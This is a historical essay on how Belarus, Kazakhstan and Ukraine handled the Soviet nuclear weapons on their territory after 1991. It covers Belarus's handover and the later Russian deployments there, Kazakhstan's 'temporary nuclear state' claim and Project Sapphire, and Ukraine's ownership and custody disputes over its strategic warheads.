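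In July 1990 the Belarusian parliament declared the republic sovereign and set a goal of making it a neutral state and a nuclear-free zone. That summer Belarus and Ukraine tried to join the NPT while they were still Soviet republics. Moscow refused to let them, as it had in 1968, because it wanted to keep inspectors out. The Belarusian foreign minister, Petr Kravchanka, then proposed a nuclear-free belt in central Europe, and by January 1992 he wanted to extend it to Scandinavia.

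A few officials did consider what the weapons might be worth. The defense minister, Pavel Kazlousky, supported disarmament but wanted a "sensible, civilized, political deal" from the West in return, and he thought Belarus should wait before sending the missiles to Russia. He wanted to keep the missiles as part of a common defense with Russia, not as a Belarusian deterrent. Kravchanka later claimed in his memoirs that signing the Lisbon Protocol had legally made Belarus a nuclear state for the eight months before it joined the NPT. This claim is hard to reconcile with the protocol itself, but it suggests that even he, the government's strongest supporter of disarmament, valued the status that came with the missiles.

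### Handing the missile divisions to Russia

More pressingly, Belarus could not easily afford the military it had inherited. The country lay on the route the German army had taken in 1941, and the Soviet Union had filled it with bases. As the CIS arrangements failed, the government turned directly to Russia for help with the cost. Domestic politics also favored turning to Russia. The nationalists who wanted more distance from Moscow had won only about a tenth of the seats in 1990, and the Communist majority hardly distinguished Belarus from Russia. One deputy, Vasil Dalgalyeu, called the two countries "a single body".

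On 20 July 1992 Russia and Belarus signed about twenty agreements, including a treaty on military coordination. They put the three missile divisions in Belarus, at Lida, Mozyr and Postavy, under Russian jurisdiction and set a two-year schedule for removing the missiles. The transfer covered the divisions' infrastructure as well as their weapons, even though under the Vienna convention Belarus had a better claim to the bases than to the missiles. Russia now controlled the missiles in Belarus by agreement, while it controlled those in Ukraine and Kazakhstan only because the command cables and launch codes led to Moscow.

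The Belarusian parliament voted to join the NPT on 4 February 1993, before Ukraine or Kazakhstan. The government had asked for neither money nor security guarantees. Kravchanka told the deputies that such demands were unnecessary because the international community would look after a non-nuclear Belarus. Shushkevich said more bluntly that the whole matter was in a certain sense "a farce", and that Belarus could not defend itself with weapons it did not control.

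The few objections to disarmament came from old-guard Communists, who wanted the Russian missiles to stay as a remnant of Soviet unity and for great-power protection. The nationalists concentrated on opposing the military agreements with Russia, which were before parliament at the same time, because they thought the agreements violated the country's neutrality. Parliament approved both disarmament and the agreements.

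American money arrived afterwards. When Shushkevich took the NPT documents to Washington in July 1993, the United States promised him 59 million dollars under Cooperative Threat Reduction, the program that Nunn and Lugar had sponsored. The program eventually made 120 million dollars available to Belarus, but relations worsened and it had committed only 77 million by the end of 1996. Even if all 77 million had gone on the missiles, Belarus would have received less than a million dollars for each. James Goodby, who negotiated the aid agreements for the United States, compared getting Belarus to disarm to "kicking open an open door".

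Belarus could probably have asked for more. The Russian parliament's condition on START would have let it hold up the treaty, as Ukraine was doing. But that would have caused a quarrel with Russia, and most Belarusian leaders wanted Russia to take over their military burden rather than pay them for it.

### Lukashenka stops the last eighteen missiles

Alyaksandr Lukashenka won the presidency in 1994 on a promise of closer ties with Russia. By July 1995 the withdrawal was well past its original two-year schedule, and 18 missiles remained. Lukashenka visited the missile troops at Lida and announced that he was suspending the transfers. He said that his predecessors had made a political mistake in sending the weapons to Russia, and that the rest should stay where they were because the two countries would soon unite.

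Lukashenka had no claim to the missiles, which Belarus had placed under Russian jurisdiction three years earlier. As leader of the host state, he could only obstruct their removal. His obstruction brought the Russian defense minister, Pavel Grachev, to Minsk on 9 December to settle the matter and promise closer defense cooperation. After another delay, the last missiles left by November 1996. Belarus had been the first of the three republics to join the NPT but was the last to get rid of its nuclear weapons. Budjeryn sees the episode as a brief attempt to use the missiles to obtain a deeper security commitment from Russia. If so, it worked, although Moscow was quite willing to strengthen its military ties with Belarus.

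### Russian weapons return to Belarus

In 2023 Russia began stationing tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus, nearly three decades after Lukashenka first asked Russia to leave its missiles there. The NPT permits this as long as Russia keeps control of the weapons. Minsk presents the arrangement as forced on it by its enemies. According to *В Белоруссии назвали «вынужденной мерой» размещение «Орешника»* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper AiF, the Belarusian side described the deployment of the Oreshnik missile as a "forced measure".

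The Oreshnik in that headline is a newer Russian missile with a range of about 3,500 kilometers, which can carry up to six nuclear warheads. According to Centrum.cz's *Zelenskyj varuje* (2026), a Czech news analysis, Vladimir Putin announced on 1 August 2025 that he and Lukashenka had chosen sites in Belarus, and Lukashenka declared on 18 December that the system had arrived. Lewis (2025), in *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus*, used satellite images to identify the likely base as a disused airfield near Krichev, five kilometers from the Russian border. Moving a missile with such a long range five kilometers past the border gains nothing, so the Czech analysis concludes that the move is political. The site also makes it easy for Russia to supply the base and to withdraw the missiles.

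Kyiv Independent's *Russian missile brigade equipped with Oreshniks deployed in Belarus* reports that Ukraine's military intelligence chief, Oleh Ivashchenko, said in September 2026 that Russia's 101st Missile Brigade was in Belarus with the Oreshnik. No public evidence confirms the number of launchers or whether complete missiles are at the base. The Russian and Belarusian armies also train together for nuclear use. In May 2026 they practiced delivering mock warheads to units in the field, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *In The Latest Russia-Belarus Non-Strategic Nuclear Exercise, Putin and Lukashenka Show Teeth* (2026).

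Putin has said that Russia keeps operational control of the Oreshnik and that Minsk may choose its targets. Without the ability to launch, the right to choose targets gives Belarus little control, like the telephones that Yeltsin offered the other republics in 1991. Belarus may have more say over whether the weapons come at all. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, argues that Russia needs Lukashenka's consent to deploy ballistic missiles there. But Ivashchenko told an interviewer that Belarus had either allowed Russia to install radio relays that guide its attack drones or had lost control of what Russia does on Belarusian soil.

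### Kazakhstan's claim to be a "temporary nuclear state"

Kazakhstan became independent without making a declaration like the Belarusian one. Nazarbayev had wanted the Soviet Union to survive, and Kazakhstan was the last republic to declare independence, on 16 December 1991. He objected to Russia alone taking over the institutions and weapons of a state that had included Kazakhstan. In an interview in November 1991, he said that Kazakhstan did not claim to be a nuclear power but would not become a "nuclear hostage" of Moscow. He proposed dual control, under which using the weapons would require a second key in Almaty.

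For some months Nazarbayev made conflicting statements about whether Kazakhstan would give up its nuclear weapons. In December he privately assured Baker that Kazakhstan would disarm and join the NPT, and asked in return for American support in joining the United Nations and the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe. At a press conference after the meeting, he said that Kazakhstan would remain a nuclear state for as long as Russia did. The United States still recognized Kazakhstan a week later. In January the French foreign minister, Roland Dumas, asked him in what capacity Kazakhstan would join the NPT. Nazarbayev replied that it would of course join as a nuclear state, since the first test on Kazakh soil had taken place in 1949.

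He was referring to the 1967 cutoff in the NPT's definition of a nuclear-weapon state. In a memorandum of 9 April 1992, the foreign ministry turned the remark into a legal argument. It reasoned that Kazakhstan met the definition because it was a successor to the Soviet Union, which had kept nuclear weapons there long before 1967. Kazakhstan would hold the status only temporarily, because it also intended to become a nuclear-free zone. The ministry openly described the advantage of keeping "powerful leverages over global processes" in the meantime. Nazarbayev added that his republic had helped to develop and make weapons components.

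This argument was slightly better than Ukraine's or Belarus's, since the Soviet Union had at least exploded its bombs in Kazakhstan. But a test counts for the state that carried it out, wherever it took place. France set off its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara in 1960, when Algeria was legally part of France, and nobody concluded that independent Algeria was a nuclear-weapon state. The NPT also has no temporary category, and Baker told Nazarbayev by telephone on 16 April that there was no "third way" under the treaty.

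Nazarbayev then tried to separate the two treaties. On 29 April he wrote to Baker asking him to remove the NPT article from the draft START protocol, arguing that it concerned a different subject and could complicate ratification. The link was essential to the Americans because START alone only reduced arsenals.

Nazarbayev gave way within three weeks. On 15 May Kazakhstan joined Russia and several other republics in the Tashkent Collective Security Treaty, a mutual defense pact. The next day he wrote to Bush that the treaty had changed his country's security situation and that Kazakhstan would join the NPT as a non-nuclear state. He still hoped to keep the missiles in place under Russian control, and he brought an officer of the Russian General Staff to Washington to help make the case, without success. He also asked the United States to promise immediate assistance if anyone used or threatened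 force against Kazakhstan. Washington offered only the standard assurances it gave every non-nuclear NPT member. On 19 May Nazarbayev signed the disarmament letter that accompanied the Lisbon Protocol.

The United States had grown more impatient because of press reports in early 1992 alleging that Kazakhstan had sold nuclear components to Iran. The Kazakh government denied the reports, but Nazarbayev later acknowledged that visitors from Iran and "some Arab states" had come that year and shown interest in the missiles.

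### Why the missiles were useless to Kazakhstan

The arsenal Kazakhstan was giving up was larger than Britain's or China's, but Kazakhstan did not control it, according to a February 1992 cable from the American ambassador, William Courtney (National Security Archive, 2014). Taking over the missiles would have required replacing nearly everything around them.

Kazakhstan had no factory that could build or repair a missile, and without the Dnipropetrovsk plant it could not have maintained its SS-18s for long. It had plenty of uranium ore and a plant for making reactor fuel, but it could neither enrich uranium nor separate plutonium, so it could not have replaced the warheads either. The officers of the missile and bomber forces were overwhelmingly Slavs, and the government could not count on their loyalty in a dispute with Russia.

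Kazakhstan also had no obvious country to deter. Nazarbayev sometimes mentioned that it lay between two nuclear powers, Russia and China. But he was about to sign a defense pact with Russia, and the missiles were aimed at the United States, whose investment he wanted. Budjeryn thinks that seizing and retargeting them would have been nearly impossible. She interprets his stance that spring as a way to delay a decision, keep American attention and gain bargaining power before the Washington visit.

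### What Kazakhstan gained

Kazakhstan gained American recognition in December 1991 on the basis of a private promise, before it had publicly committed itself to anything. Its alliance with Russia came from the treaty signed in Tashkent, and Nazarbayev would presumably have wanted that alliance with or without missiles. When critics at home accused him of capitulating, he answered that Russia's nuclear umbrella was the country's best guarantee. His former foreign minister, Mikhail Isinaliev, had begged him not to yield to Russian and American pressure, and nationalists protested outside parliament.

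During the same visit to Washington, Nazarbayev was to sign an oil deal with Chevron, which planned to invest 50 billion dollars over forty years in the Tengiz field on the Caspian Sea. This was the largest sum involved in the visit, but it was not payment for the missiles, because Chevron wanted the oil for its own reasons. Still, a state in open dispute with Washington over nuclear weapons would have been a riskier place to invest, and Nazarbayev plainly understood this. He told Bush, "I want a grand and powerful US presence."

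American aid for disarmament was much smaller. In November 1992 Senator Lugar told Nazarbayev that $100 million to $200 million would be available for destroying silos and missiles, and that more could follow for removing and storing warheads. Nazarbayev asked that the Americans train Kazakh specialists as well as Russians. In February 1993 General William Burns, the head of the US delegation on dismantlement, reported that Kazakhstan had still not signed any specific agreement on it.

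By then Kazakhstan had ratified START, on 2 July 1992, before any other party. It delayed joining the NPT because Ukraine was still bargaining, and the Kazakh government wanted to be sure of receiving any concession that Ukraine won. Parliament voted to join on 13 December 1993, with one vote against, during a visit by Vice President Al Gore.

Kazakhstan had to destroy its missile silos where they stood, which is why Lugar had offered money for the work. The warheads went to Russia, the only successor state with plants that could dismantle them. The 40 heavy bombers also went to Russia and were the easiest to move, because their mostly Slavic crews could fly them out. Kazakhstan finished transferring its nuclear weapons before the last missiles left Belarus in November 1996.

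### Project Sapphire

Kazakhstan did sell some of the nuclear material it inherited. The Ulba Metallurgical Plant at Ust-Kamenogorsk, in the east of the country, had made highly enriched uranium fuel for Soviet Alfa-class submarines. When the Soviet Union dissolved, the unused material stayed in the plant's warehouse. Local officials had known little about it because Ulba was in a closed city. Kazakh authorities found the uranium in 1992 while taking stock of what Moscow had left behind, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Sapphire*.

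*Project Sapphire* (Kassenova, 2022) describes how Kazakhstan's government decided to quietly offer the uranium to the United States. The plant that held it was almost bankrupt, its workers had gone months without pay, and the country was about to admit international inspectors. In September 1993 the plant's director, Vitalii Mette, met the American diplomat Andy Weber in the office of a hunting equipment company and mentioned that he had some uranium. In December he sent Weber a note that read "U235, 90 percent, 600 kilos." The uranium was enough for about twenty bombs and had little protection.

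The US government took a month to react. Some officials would have preferred Russia to take the uranium back so that they didn't have to deal with it, but Russia did not want it. Its prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, told Gore that the Americans could have it, and Yeltsin was indifferent when Nazarbayev raised the matter. Kassenova suggests that Russia's nuclear ministry may have forgotten about the stock, since Soviet plants kept poor records of their material.

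Nazarbayev let American experts inspect the uranium early in 1994. From 14 October to 11 November, a team of 31 Americans repacked it into 448 shipping containers, working twelve hours a day, six days a week. Trucks took the containers to the airport at night, and on 20 and 21 November American military planes flew the uranium to Delaware, on its way to a secure plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

Published accounts give different weights for the cargo. Most of the differences come from rounding and from what each source counted:

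| Source | Figure | Probable explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Budjeryn | 500 kg | Rounded from "half a ton" in press accounts, or the uranium-235 content alone |
| U.S. Department of Energy, October 1994 | About 566 kg | Estimate made before the shipment |
| Nuclear Threat Initiative | 581 kg | Amount transferred |
| Mette's note; U.S. Department of Energy, 1995 | About 600 kg | Round number for the same material |
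| Russian atomic energy ministry | 194 kg | Probably a partial count |

The figure of 581 kilograms, the most precise and the one to be preferred, comes from *Ulba Metallurgical Plant*, a profile of the site by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonproliferation group. The profile gives an average enrichment of 89 to 90 percent, so the cargo held roughly 520 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that matters for a bomb, which may be another reason some accounts give 500. The slightly lower estimate appears in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Finding of No Significant Impact*, an environmental review from just before the airlift. Some descriptions mention more than two tons because, as the review explains, the uranium was contained in some 2,200 kilograms of alloy, metal and oxide, most of it beryllium. The Russian ministry's much lower total covered only alloy tablets and oxide powder.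 The American inventory also included uranium metal and a great deal of machining scrap, which could account for part of the gap, but both Kazakh and American reports contradict the Russian figure.

The price is still not public. The U.S. Department of Energy (1995) stated in its later plan for diluting the uranium into reactor fuel that the purchase agreement was classified. The Nuclear Threat Initiative cites estimates of 10 to 20 million dollars, part in cash and part in goods, including 102 computers, 20 cameras, eight pursuit vehicles with radios and medical supplies. That is between 17,000 and 34,000 dollars a kilogram, which was a reasonable price. Russia received about 34,000 dollars a kilogram when it sold the United States 500 tons of uranium from warheads, based on Budjeryn's total of some 17 billion dollars.

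Kazakhstan's legal claim to the uranium was no stronger than its claim to the warheads. The uranium was movable, and the Soviet Union had intended it for submarines unconnected to Kazakhstan, so the Vienna convention would arguably have put it in the common pool. But Kazakhstan had physical custody of the uranium, could sell it without anyone's codes, and faced no rival claimant. Kassenova also distinguishes the weapons, which the government never commanded, from the nuclear material and plants, which it fully controlled.

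The plant stayed in Kazakhstan but still depended on Russian enterprises, which supplied its low-enriched uranium and turned its pellets into fuel rods. In the late 1990s the Russian fuel company TVEL asked for 51 percent of Ulba. Kazakhstan refused to give up a majority but agreed to exchange 34 percent for shares in three Russian firms. Since 2017 the plant has housed a reserve of reactor-grade uranium that the International Atomic Energy Agency owns and Kazakhstan guards. RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire* reports that in 2026 Kazakhstan offered to store Iran's enriched uranium there as part of a peace deal between Iran and the United States.

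### The test range at Semipalatinsk

Nobody contested the Semipalatinsk test range, where the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949 and its first hydrogen bomb in 1955. It carried out 456 tests there through 1989, 116 of them above ground. Kazakhstan received the range as immovable property and was left with the contaminated land and the sick people around it. The convention's rules for dividing property cover who owns such a site but not who pays to clean it up.

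Kazakhstan had stopped the nuclear testing before it became independent. A protest movement called Nevada-Semipalatinsk formed in 1989 under the poet Olzhas Suleimenov. Chernobyl had strengthened opposition to the authorities in Belarus and Ukraine, but Nevada-Semipalatinsk worked closely with Nazarbayev. He signed a decree closing the range on 29 August 1991, the anniversary of the first test. Moscow agreed to the closure, which still left it with a test site in the Russian Arctic.

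The Semipalatinsk test range had no military value to Kazakhstan, but Nazarbayev used its history in two diplomatic arguments. Early in 1992 he cited the tests as evidence that Kazakhstan was a nuclear state. After his concession in May, his government published secret records of the tests' effects, and he cited their victims as a reason to give up the weapons. The second argument served him better because it helped build the reputation for disarmament that later brought Kazakhstan American aid. Part of the payment for the Ulba uranium went to medical care in the Semipalatinsk region.

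### How ties to Russia shaped the bargaining

The three republics' relations with Russia explain their different responses better than American pressure does, since all three faced the same American demand. The Belarusian leadership saw Russia as a partner that would take over an expensive burden, so it had no reason to bargain with the missiles. Lukashenka later did bargain with them, but to gain more Russian protection rather than to distance Belarus from Russia.

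Nazarbayev also wanted a common defense with Russia, with Kazakhstan as a partner in whatever succeeded the Soviet Union rather than a client of Russia as its sole heir. In her dissertation, Budjeryn traces Kazakhstan's nuclear claims to this wish to preserve a shared military space, and Ukraine's to a search for recognized equality with Russia after centuries of domination. Nazarbayev conceded the day after the Tashkent treaty gave him his alliance, which fits her account but does not prove it, because Baker had already ruled out the alternative in April and the Washington visit was days away. But Baker had refused Ukraine too, and Ukraine neither had nor wanted an alliance with Russia.

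Ukraine's resistance also benefited Belarus and Kazakhstan, which had not resisted. Kazakhstan had delayed its NPT vote to see what Ukraine would obtain. In December 1994, Belarus and Kazakhstan both received the security assurances that Ukraine had spent two years demanding.

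## Ukraine's strategic warheads: who owned, guarded and could fire them

By February 1993 Kazakhstan had ratified START and Belarus had voted to join the NPT. Ukraine had done neither, and it still had some 1,900 strategic warheads. Its government claimed to own them and Ukrainian troops gradually took over guarding them, but only Moscow could order a launch. Kyiv could argue for payment because it claimed ownership, and it could refuse to hand the warheads over because its troops guarded them. But it could not launch them, so it had no usable deterrent, and historians still argue over whether it could have built one.

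### The claim to own the parts

*Interpreting the Bomb* (Sinovets and Budjeryn, 2017) traces Ukraine's claim to the weapons back to September 1991, when Yeltsin suggested that all Soviet nuclear weapons should go to Russia. Vyacheslav Chornovil, a leader of the opposition party Rukh, replied that Ukraine, like Russia and Kazakhstan, was a rightful heir to the Soviet Union's military resources, including its nuclear weapons. He still wanted Ukraine to eliminate the weapons, but through treaties with the nuclear states.

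Fifteen months later the government adopted a more careful version, which the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Ukraine (1992) set out in a memorandum to the embassies in Kyiv on 11 December. The ministry first complained that embassies and foreign newspapers often distorted Ukraine's position, and that there was talk of some states halting their economic programs. According to Budjeryn's summary, it then argued that Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine had all acquired "undeniable equal rights" to become nuclear-weapon states when the Soviet Union dissolved. The ministry said that Ukraine did not intend to possess nuclear weapons and so, in keeping with Article II of the NPT, had not tried to gain control of the explosive devices on its territory. But it claimed that Ukraine had "ownership rights" to every component of the warheads, tactical as well as strategic.

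The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Ukraine (1993) reported that Ukraine refined its position further in talks with Russia the following March. Its negotiators maintained that the weapons on Ukrainian territory belonged to no state, but that Ukraine owned all the components. They said the successor states had transferred the right to use the weapons to the CIS joint command, and that Ukraine neither had control over their use nor wanted it.

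Ukraine claimed ownership of all the parts of a warhead but not of the warhead itself, which belonged to nobody, so that it could ask for the value of the parts without claiming a weapon. The NPT forbids a non-nuclear state to receive or control nuclear weapons, but it does not mention title to the uranium inside them. Ukraine's position fits the reading of the Vienna convention suggested earlier, under which it had a right to compensation but not to possession.

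The claim was weaker on which warheads it covered. If the four states had equal rights as successors, each should have had a share of the whole Soviet arsenal, including the warheads in Russia. Ukraine instead claimed only the warheads on its own soil, along with tactical warheads that had already been moved to Russia, so its criterion was apparently where a weapon had been at independence. This was hard to defend legally, but it made sense as a bargaining position because Ukraine could withhold the warheads it had and had no realistic prospect of getting others from Russia.

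Ukrainian politicians also disagreed about what ownership meant. Kravchuk and the diplomats thought it entitled Ukraine to compensation, security guarantees and recognition as Russia's equal. Yuriy Kostenko, the environment minister and leader of the parliamentary group studying START and the NPT, thought these claims far too modest and insisted that Ukraine was already a nuclear state in law and in fact. Dmytro Pavlychko, who chaired the Rada's foreign relations committee, told deputies in June 1993 that becoming non-nuclear was an intention and not an obligation, and that Ukraine should move toward it very slowly.

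### Russia's objection and the American way round it

Russian officials replied that the NPT recognizes only states with nuclear weapons and states without them. On this view, Ukraine could not be a temporary nuclear power or a non-nuclear state that owned warheads. They were also suspicious of the memorandum's wording. A Russian account of the dispute, published in *Russia in Global Affairs*, points out that the treaty ties nuclear status to possession of "nuclear weapons" or "other nuclear explosive devices", and treats the Ukrainian phrase "all components of nuclear warheads" as an attempt at evasion.

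A government that secretly wanted the bomb would hardly have disclaimed control of it in writing to every embassy in the capital, though the Ukrainian diplomats surely chose the phrase with the treaty in mind. The Russian reply also proved less than Russian officials thought, because Ukraine had not yet joined the NPT and the treaty did not bind it. Even for members, the treaty determines who may control a warhead, while the two governments were largely arguing over who should be paid for one. Russia was also defending its position as the only nuclear successor and would not concede any Ukrainian claim that might weaken that position. Talks in January and March 1993 broke down on this point.

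A more recent article, *Ukraine, The Budapest Memorandum And The Question Of Nuclear "Inheritance"*, supports Russia's position on ownership, though it is not sympathetic to Russia. It mainly argues that a state does not own weapons just because they are on its territory, and points out that Belgium and Turkey host American bombs without owning them. That is true, but the United States still exists and can claim its bombs. The Soviet Union had dissolved, and the dispute was about who had inherited its weapons. The article also dismisses the Ukrainian claim as a last-minute gesture because it dates the first formal version to November 1993, although the ministry's memorandum is almost a year older. Its better evidence is that Belarus and Kazakhstan accepted that the weapons on their territory were Russian property.

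American diplomats avoided the argument over ownership as far as they could, and Pifer recalls that they found it sterile. They treated the missiles and bombers as if they were Ukrainian and negotiated directly with Kyiv about destroying them. They did not say who owned the warheads, but they made clear that Ukraine had a right to the commercial value of the highly enriched uranium inside. That right was most of what Ukraine's diplomats meant by ownership, and recognizing it did not require Russia to concede that Ukraine owned the warheads.

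### Administrative control and the military oath

Ukraine took custody of the strategic weapons in stages. On 5 April 1992, at the height of the dispute over the Black Sea Fleet, Kravchuk ordered the defense ministry to take "direct" control of all armed forces in Ukraine and "administrative" control of the strategic ones. The ministry set up a Center for Administrative Control of the Strategic Nuclear Forces to oversee everything about the missile and bomber units except command and control. Kyiv would presumably handle matters such as pay, supplies and appointments, while launch orders still came from the joint command in Moscow.

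The oath a sentry at a warhead depot had sworn was a better guide to whom he would obey than any decree, though Budjeryn warns that information on the oaths is sparse. By her account, bomber units at Uzyn and Pryluky had taken the Ukrainian oath by mid-1992, as had many of the missile units at Pervomaisk and Khmelnytskyi. The troops guarding the central warhead depots had taken it by mid-1993. The top commanders of the missile forces kept their oath to the Soviet Union until early 1994.

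This transfer worried both governments. In Soviet times a single directorate of the defense ministry in Moscow had managed maintenance of all warheads. According to the account in Russia in Global Affairs, Ukrainian control threw this work into confusion and made the rules on access to the warheads increasingly vague. Russia had an obvious interest in saying so, but documents published by the Wilson Center show that Ukrainian leaders also feared for the safety of warheads that depended on Russian servicing, which Russia might also use as leverage.

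### Pifer and Budjeryn on the warhead depots

Budjeryn wrote in *Inheriting the Bomb* that Ukrainians guarded the warhead stores at the bases but that Moscow still controlled the three central depots. She thought it did so through the Twelfth Main Directorate, the branch of the Russian defense ministry responsible for nuclear warheads. Pifer challenged her account of the depots in the 2025 forum on the book in the *Journal of Cold War Studies*. The State Department had originally believed as she did, but in the autumn of 1993 Ukrainian officials told the Americans that all military personnel in Ukraine outside the Black Sea Fleet had sworn loyalty to Ukraine in 1992, and that only Ukrainians ran the depots. Retired senior Russian officers confirmed to Pifer in 2008 and 2019 that the warheads had been in sole Ukrainian custody. They said they had trusted the Ukrainian officers to act responsibly,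 largely because they had served together in the Soviet missile forces.

Budjeryn conceded the point in her reply. After her book went to print, she had obtained a memoir by General Mykola Filatov, who commanded the missile division at Pervomaisk. Filatov wrote that the depots joined the Ukrainian armed forces in 1992. Two of them were first under the 43rd Missile Army, which ran all the missile bases in Ukraine, then for a time under the new Center, and then under the 43rd again. Pifer's version therefore has support from both Ukrainian and Russian officers.

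The dates still do not quite agree. If everyone had sworn the Ukrainian oath in 1992, the depot guards cannot have waited until 1993 to swear it, or the senior missile commanders until February 1994. Pifer admits that he does not know how to explain the discrepancy, and Budjeryn's reply does not address it. Perhaps the depots were formally transferred in 1992 and the oaths followed unit by unit, with the generals last. In that case "sole custody" describes 1993 better than 1992. The Ukrainian officials who briefed the Americans also had reason to make their control sound complete.

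Older descriptions of the strategic forces as a Russian enclave need correcting, because by mid-1993 they no longer fitted the depots in Ukraine. Joseph Harahan, who wrote a history of the Cooperative Threat Reduction program, described the missile armies in the three republics as led by Russian generals and run by Russian officers and men whose "professional loyalty was to Russia". The article on nuclear "inheritance" relies heavily on this passage, which may be a fair description of early 1992.

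Budjeryn thinks physical custody strengthens her view that Ukraine had more freedom to decide than most accounts allow, but that it did little to change the reasons for disarming. This seems right. Ukrainian guards could not have made the warheads usable, but they could have refused to let a trainload of them leave, whereas the last tactical warheads had left in 1992 without Kravchuk's knowledge.

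### The blocking button

Kravchuk's main worry about launch control was that Russia might fire a missile from Ukraine. At a press conference in April 1992 he asked why Ukrainians should suffer retaliation for a decision made elsewhere. His telephone for consulting the other leaders had no link to the system for authorizing a launch. He wanted a device, which the Ukrainians called a "blocking button", that would let him stop a launch.

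Yakiv Aizenberg directed Khartron, the Kharkiv works that designed guidance systems for Soviet missiles. At the Defense Council meeting of 2 April 1992, he confirmed that Ukraine could not integrate such a button into the command system without Russia's agreement. The system's Soviet designers had not provided for a second government to intervene. A week later the Rada still called for "technical means" to prevent the use of nuclear weapons from Ukrainian territory, but apparently nothing came of it.

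In September 1992 Kravchuk told *The Daily Telegraph* that Ukraine and the CIS strategic command had worked out a procedure for him to exchange codes with General Volodymyr Mikhtyuk, commander of the 43rd Missile Army. Mikhtyuk was not to carry out a launch order from Moscow unless Kravchuk had given him a code orally.

Ukrainian officials told Pifer and his colleagues that Kravchuk's control was stronger than this. They said he had to give his own launch order in addition to Moscow's, and they seemed confident that the missiles would otherwise stay in their silos. Budjeryn answers that both accounts describe the same arrangement, since the spoken code was that order. She calls it a procedural form of control, because only the Russian president had the briefcase and the authorization code. Kravchuk could not launch anything, and his power to prevent a launch depended entirely on Mikhtyuk's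 willingness to refuse an order from Moscow.

Kravchuk had more than a promise of consultation, because Mikhtyuk, a general based in Ukraine, had agreed to wait for his word. But this veto depended on Mikhtyuk keeping to the agreement. If Budjeryn's dates for the oaths are correct, Mikhtyuk was presumably one of the top commanders who had not yet sworn loyalty to Ukraine. In that case, Kravchuk relied for more than a year on an officer with no formal duty to obey him. No crisis tested the arrangement.

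### The proposals to keep the SS-24s

Ukrainians who wanted to keep some of the weapons nearly always had the 46 SS-24 missiles in mind. These were newer than the Russian-built SS-19s, which contained toxic, corrosive liquid fuel and would reach the end of their service life in 1998.

Stanislav Konyukhov, the chief designer at the Pivdenne bureau, told the April 1992 meeting that Ukraine should not rush to dismantle the SS-24s. He suggested that Russia could maintain Ukraine's warheads in return for the work Ukraine's missile factory did on SS-18s in Russia. He wanted to replace the missiles gradually with precise conventional weapons that his bureau would develop, and did not propose a permanent nuclear force.

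Kostenko turned the idea into a political program. At the Atlantic Council in Washington in September 1992, he and a fellow deputy argued that Ukraine would remain a "temporary nuclear power" for the foreseeable future. Before the Rada voted on disarmament, he wanted other states to recognize Ukraine's ownership of the warheads, the United States to commit money for dismantling them, and Ukraine to recover their uranium and plutonium. He also wanted robust security guarantees from the nuclear powers. His group favored keeping the SS-24s for as long as they lasted, to give Ukraine time to find other means of defense. Kostenko has since insisted that he never considered a long-term deterrent. In the forum, Sinovets describes him as believing that even weapons Ukraine could not fire made it safer. There is some logic to this, since anyone planning an invasion would have had to consider what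 might happen to several hundred warheads during a war.

Only Volodymyr Tolubko, a deputy and retired general who had commanded the Pervomaisk division, spoke openly of deterrence. In April 1992 he told the Rada that its non-nuclear declaration had been "romantic and premature", and that the 46 SS-24s were enough to "deter any aggressor". Later that year he argued that a nuclear deterrent would cost less than modernizing a large conventional army. In a July 1993 memorandum to the Ukrainian leadership, he wrote that Ukraine could not afford a nuclear program alone and should operate the missiles together with Russia, which would save it from the fate of Grenada, Yugoslavia and Iraq. The aggressor he had in mind was evidently the United States. The foreign ministry replied that Moscow would agree only in return for a close political and military union, which most Ukrainian leaders wanted to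 avoid.

Some in the Russian military also supported a joint force. General Anatoliy Lopata, Ukraine's chief of general staff, recalled that the Russian deputy defense minister, Boris Gromov, proposed one as late as 1994. The strategic forces would stay in Ukraine under Russian operational control, while Ukraine would have administrative control and the ability to block a launch. Lopata claims that the two defense establishments signed some preliminary documents before Ukraine's foreign ministry stopped the deal. If his account is accurate, Kravchuk could have had something like his blocking button, but only by accepting the alliance with Russia that he had tried to escape since 1991.

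Support for keeping the SS-24s grew during 1993. Leonid Kuchma, the prime minister and a former director of the Pivdenmash missile factory, backed the idea in June. When Kravchuk and Yeltsin met at Massandra in Crimea in September, the Russian draft required "all" warheads to be removed from Ukraine. The Ukrainians wanted it to cover only those under START, which on their reading left out the SS-24s, and the summit failed. In November the Rada approved START on the understanding that Ukraine would cut its missiles by 36 percent and its warheads by 42 percent. Counting only the warheads on missiles, Ukraine could have met both figures by scrapping 87 SS-19s and no SS-24s. In August 1994 Kuchma, by then president, still intended to keep the 46 SS-24s, though with conventional warheads.

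The SS-24, however, was the wrong missile for deterring Russia. Bruce Blair, an American command-and-control specialist cited by Sinovets and Budjeryn, put its minimum range at 2,700 kilometers, so it could not hit targets in European Russia. The Soviet military had tested the older SS-19 at ranges of about 1,000 kilometers, roughly the distance from Khmelnytskyi to Moscow. A government that seriously planned to deter Russia would have tried to keep the SS-19. Nobody in Kyiv tried to, and Ukraine began taking its first SS-19 regiment out of service in July 1993. This is better evidence of Ukrainian intentions than anything politicians told interviewers decades later.

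### Mearsheimer, Miller and the price of isolation

John Mearsheimer, an American scholar of international relations at the University of Chicago, made the best-known case for a Ukrainian nuclear deterrent in *Foreign Affairs* in 1993. He argued that Ukraine could not defend itself against a nuclear-armed Russia with conventional weapons, and he expected no state, including the United States, to give it a meaningful security guarantee. He therefore considered Ukrainian nuclear weapons "imperative to maintain peace" and thought Ukraine would inevitably keep them.

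Steven Miller of Harvard argued against a Ukrainian deterrent in the same issue. The day after an organization distributed Ukrainian translations of both articles, Rada deputies asked for 70 more copies of Mearsheimer's and none of Miller's.

Mearsheimer mispredicted what Ukraine would do, but he was right about the guarantee. His premises show that Ukraine had good reason to want a deterrent, but not that it could get one or would have been safe in the meantime. Like Miller, Ukraine's foreign ministry concluded that keeping the weapons would be a mistake. In February 1993 it advised the country's leaders that the benefits were dubious, and that keeping them would violate the nonproliferation regime and set a dangerous precedent for other states close to having the bomb.

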